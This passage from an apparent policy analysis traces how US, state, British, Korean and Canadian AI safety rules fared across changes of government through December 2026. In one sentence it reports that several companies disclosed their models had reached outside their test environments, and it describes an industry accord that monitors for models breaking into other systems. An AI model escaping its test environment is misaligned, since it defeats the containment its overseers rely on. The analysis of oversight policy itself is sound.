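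By contrast, large majorities of both parties supported the law forcing the sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19 to sell, and allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was in progress. App stores that kept distributing TikTok after the deadline risked fines of up to $5,000 per user.

On January 20, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he extended the delay repeatedly. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the attorney general assured them that they would face no penalty. Neither Congress nor any court forced the government to enforce the law. About 170 million Americans used TikTok and would have noticed if it disappeared, while the law's benefit, less exposure to Chinese surveillance and propaganda, was small for each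 person and hard to see.

The threat of a ban still gave ByteDance a reason to negotiate, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the US business in January 2026. But for a year, one president decided whether to enforce a recent law that both parties had supported. If an AI testing law relied on a federal agency for enforcement, it could also go unenforced, and the public might not notice, since the tests take place inside companies.

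### Comparing legal form with a party label

A calculation with invented figures can show how much a rule's legal form matters. Suppose that each time the presidency changes parties, an executive order has a 60 percent chance of being revoked and a statute has a 10 percent chance of being repealed. The order would have about a 6 percent chance of surviving three changes (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the statute would have about a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The three most recent changes of party took place within eight years, in January 2017, 2021 and 2025.

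To compare this with the effect of a party label, suppose those risks apply to party-coded rules and are half as large for rules without a label.

| Invented rule | Risk at each change of party | Chance of surviving three changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order without a party label | 30% | 34% |
| Order with a party label | 60% | 6% |
| Statute without a party label | 5% | 86% |
| Statute with a party label | 10% | 73% |

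A party label lowers the order's chance of survival by 28 percentage points and the statute's by 13. Legal form makes a bigger difference, since even a statute with a party label is more than twice as likely to survive as an order without one. The label would have to raise the statute's risk from 5 percent to 30 percent to make it as likely to fall as the unlabeled order. The labeled statute is therefore the better choice for supporters who must pick between the two, unless insisting on a statute means getting nothing.

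Non-enforcement can remove much of this advantage. If a hostile administration ignores the party-coded statute half the time, the chance that the statute is both in force and enforced after the third change falls to about 36 percent, close to the 34 percent for the neutral order. The statute would still have an advantage in the long run, because a later president could resume enforcing it without asking Congress.

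The calculation also uses the same risk for every change of party, but the second of three changes brings back the party that made the rule, which has little reason to end it. If only the first and third changes carry a risk, the party-coded order's chance of survival rises to 16 percent and the statute's to 81 percent. The first hostile government is probably more dangerous than later ones, since companies and other groups will have had less time to adapt to the rule. If the statute's risk were 20 percent at the first change, 7 percent at the second and 3 percent at the third, it would still have about a 72 percent chance of surviving all three, but most of the danger would come at the first.

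## What happened to AI safety rules when governments changed

The most ambitious US AI safety rule to go through a change of party was an executive order, the form that is easiest to undo. Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the revocation did not cancel actions agencies had already taken under the order. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that directed his advisers to review those actions and have agencies suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

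### The pieces of Biden's order

The requirement to report on large training runs ended. Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power over industry for national defense. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protections against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one.

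Companies complied for a while. About a year after the order, the Department of Commerce announced that developers had given it their test results and training plans. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to give the reporting a firmer legal basis, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the department did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump's freeze on pending regulations then stopped it, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards. If Commerce had completed the regulation by early 2024, Trump's officials would probably have had to repeal it through the full public procedure.

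A second proposed regulation, which would have made cloud computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, stalled in the same way. It stalled even though Biden had based the reporting requirement partly on an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

The AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, survived under a new name. Commerce had created it under older powers, so the revocation did not directly affect it. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Lawmakers from both parties had sponsored bills to do so. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the institute would at least get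 a new name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that regulation had been passed off as national security. It continued testing models, and on May 5, 2026, it announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, EY reported.

The administration kept most of the guidance on how federal agencies themselves use AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office rescinded Biden's two memos and issued two of its own. Agencies must still appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses, and they must still test risky systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and let people intervene. The new memos merged two categories of sensitive use into one called "high-impact," removed election infrastructure from the list of examples, and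 moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. They also tightened one rule by requiring agencies to disclose any waivers they grant. Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, and *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, likewise concluded that much of the earlier structure remained.

Some smaller parts of the order survived and others did not. Guidelines that the government had already published stayed in circulation. A pilot program giving researchers access to computing power continued, and Trump's July 2025 AI plan endorsed it. But the order had also created an AI safety board to advise the Department of Homeland Security. Its members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai. The department dismissed them all in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory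 committees.

### Did a company leader bring the order down?

The timing makes it unlikely that AI company leaders' support for Trump led him to revoke Biden's AI executive order. The Republican platform had promised repeal before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, describes the revocation as a kept campaign promise. Greg Brockman gave to Trump's super PAC in 2025, after the revocation, according to election filings cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Musk was Trump's largest backer when the order was revoked, but he had also backed California's stricter SB 1047.

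Republicans gave other reasons. In their platform, they said the order hindered innovation and presented it as opposed to free speech, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Repeals Biden's Executive Order on AI Development and Use*. Some Republicans in Congress also thought a law meant for wartime production was the wrong tool for collecting test results.

The administration dropped the duties that fell on companies but kept most of the safeguards on the federal government's own use of AI, along with a testing body that companies wanted. This fits an ordinary Republican preference for lighter regulation better than a wish to undo everything Biden had done, which would have made the federal safeguards an easy target. Those safeguards may also have survived because they grew out of an order Trump signed in 2020.

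### The return to testing

Sixteen months after dropping the reporting duties, the same administration set up its own review of frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street bank chiefs (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

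Officials acted on Anthropic's warning even though the government and the company were in court against each other at the time. This counts against the theory that a partisan company's evidence loses its credibility. Officials could check the warning, because people can test whether a flaw that a model finds in a bank's software is real. Anthropic was also giving up sales by restricting Mythos, which made the warning look less like lobbying. Officials might have been less willing to act on a claim about a danger that nobody can test yet.

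Company leaders did affect Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats. He was due to sign it on May 21 but canceled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version without a ceremony on June 2.

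That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use secret tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Agencies had until August 1 to design the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment, although CAISI had announced its agreements four weeks earlier.

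Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled." Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly supported it but worried that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government use the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. An executive's quarrel with a president could then affect how officials apply a rule, even if the rule stays in force.

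### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. The signers were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Huang, Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether models behave as intended) during training and use. This covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
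2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding," and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised to. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day, Trump said he would not support "guardrails," and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

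The signers included donors to Trump's side, a Harris supporter and several executives who had courted Trump. Their rival loyalties didn't keep them from accepting the same text, though it was easy to sign because it carried no penalties. They disagreed at once about what it meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks credited Trump's leadership and declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

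Trump has since created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to work with the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on October 4 that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter and started a 120-day clock, which runs out in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models from the president's council of science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Sacks, a leading critic of Anthropic, was chairing that council in September, so he may shape the government's account of the risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force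 also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

On December 3, the six companies agreed to their first deadlines. They are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee meetings by January 31, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Ferguson's role could matter because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public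 promise can sometimes count as deception.

| | Biden's reporting duties (2023) | Trump's June order (2026) | September accord (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory? | Yes | No | No |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those with advanced hacking abilities, as judged by the NSA director | Frontier models |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats |
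| Who tests | The developer | The government | The developer, checked by an outside auditor |
| Who gets the results | The Commerce Department | Federal agencies, which may share them with developers | A committee of the developer's board |

The administration resumed testing but did not restore legal duties. It went further than Biden's reporting rules in one respect, because officials can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results. The accord gives the government less, since the reports go to company boards.

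Frightening events are the most likely reason for the return. The June order came after Mythos, and the accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments. Elections probably mattered too. Republicans were five weeks from the midterms, and in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It is harder to separate the effects of events and elections on the accord than on the June order, which Trump signed quietly and only after weakening it.

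### State laws under federal attack

The administration's campaign against state AI laws matters because binding duties on frontier developers now come from the states. After the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on those laws from a bill in 2025, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 order, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened some states' broadband money. He also proposed that any federal law overriding the states leave their child safety rules in place.

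The December order criticized Colorado's law by name, and the Justice Department later joined a suit against the law brought by Musk's company xAI. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes that step as following from the order. This is the closest thing in the record to an administration and a friendly executive bringing down a state rule together. But the officials who enacted the law already had doubts about it when xAI sued. Colorado's Democratic governor had asked for changes when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had delayed it once.

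The three main state laws on frontier models remain in place. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

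No court had blocked any of the three state laws by early December 2026, though the federal task force can still challenge them and a federal statute could override them all. None of the three states has changed governing party since passing its law. The governors who signed the New York and Illinois laws were re-elected in November.

New York's law lost the most force, even though the state's government had not changed. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on condition that the legislature amend it to look more like California's. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The industry had lobbied hard against the original bill.

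Illinois will also legally require outside audits, which are only voluntary under Trump's accord. If Republicans who praised the accord attack the Illinois audits, they can't be objecting to auditing itself. They may object to the audits being mandatory, to regulation by states, or to the Democrats who wrote the law. Their response to a federal audit bill with a Republican sponsor would help to show which.

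### Britain, South Korea and Canada

Britain's AI testing institute survived a change of government without a political fight. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute and its mission of testing frontier models. In February 2025, Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute, narrowed its focus to dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and dropped its work on bias and free speech.

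Four months later, the Trump administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name. A center-left government and a right-wing one had made much the same change, so party ideology alone doesn't explain it well. Governments were then competing for AI investment, and "security" was easier to promote than "safety."

In Britain, Musk repeatedly attacked the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, and called for a new election. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, after leaving office. Neither seems to have affected the institute, which Labour had already chosen to keep and which imposes no duties on companies. Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

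South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, twelve days after impeaching the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over his declaration of martial law. Of the 264 members voting, 260 supported the act. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, and the act took effect on schedule in January 2026. Its requirements include that developers of models above a computing threshold assess and reduce risks. Lee's government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

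The Korean case is a weaker test than it looks, because Lee's party already had a majority in parliament when the act passed and had voted for it, so Lee had little reason to attack it as president. Company leaders also had less room for partisan giving, because South Korea bans political donations by companies. Lee did bring in executives from the technology firms Naver and LG, but as officials in senior AI posts rather than as donors.

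Canada's proposed AI safety rules failed to become law even though the same party stayed in power. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Critics thought it was too vague, and it was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. The Liberals won the next election under Mark Carney, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would emphasize regulation less and did not revive the bill as it stood. The best-known executive to object to Canadian AI rules was Shopify's Tobi Lütke, who rejected a voluntary code in 2023 because he thought the country needed builders more than referees. He did not tie his objection to a party.

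### How little these cases prove

In these countries, the governing party has changed only three times with an important AI safety rule already in place: in Britain in 2024, and in the United States and South Korea in 2025. Biden's reporting duties, which one party had imposed alone, ended. The British institute and the Korean act, which both main parties had supported or accepted, lasted. We would expect this pattern if being associated with one party endangers a rule. But if one of the three had been certain to end for an unrelated reason, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that it was the one imposed by a single party.

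Reasons unrelated to company leaders' politics are also easy to find. The American rule was an executive order, while the Korean one was a statute and the British institute placed no burden on companies. Counting the parts of Biden's order separately would not add much evidence, because one administration decided what happened to all of them. None of the cases isolates the effect of a company leader's politics. The only clear example of a partisan leader opposing a rule in court is that of Musk's company in Colorado, and it doesn't isolate that effect because the law's own supporters were already rewriting it.

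| Rule | Legal form | Party support at adoption | Change of party since? | Fate by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's reporting duties | Executive order | Democratic president alone | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Agency body | Democratic administration, with some support in both parties | Yes | Renamed CAISI and still testing models |
| Guidance on federal use of AI | White House memos | Democratic administration | Yes | Replaced in 2025, with most safeguards kept |
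| Trump's model review | Executive order | Republican president, with praise from a leading Democrat | No | In force, voluntary |
| September accord | Signed commitment | Republican president and six companies | No | First deadlines set, no penalties |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Nearly all Democrats, few Republicans | Not in the state | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Votes from both parties | Not in the state | Weakened on signing, takes effect in January 2027 |
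| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | Signed by a Democratic governor | Not in the state | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act (mainly automated decisions) | State statute | Democratic sponsor and governor | In Washington only | Blocked, then replaced by a narrower law |
| British AI Safety Institute | Government body | Conservative government, accepted by Labour | Yes | Renamed and kept |
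| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | Nearly unanimous | Yes | In force, with fines delayed |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill | Liberal government | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
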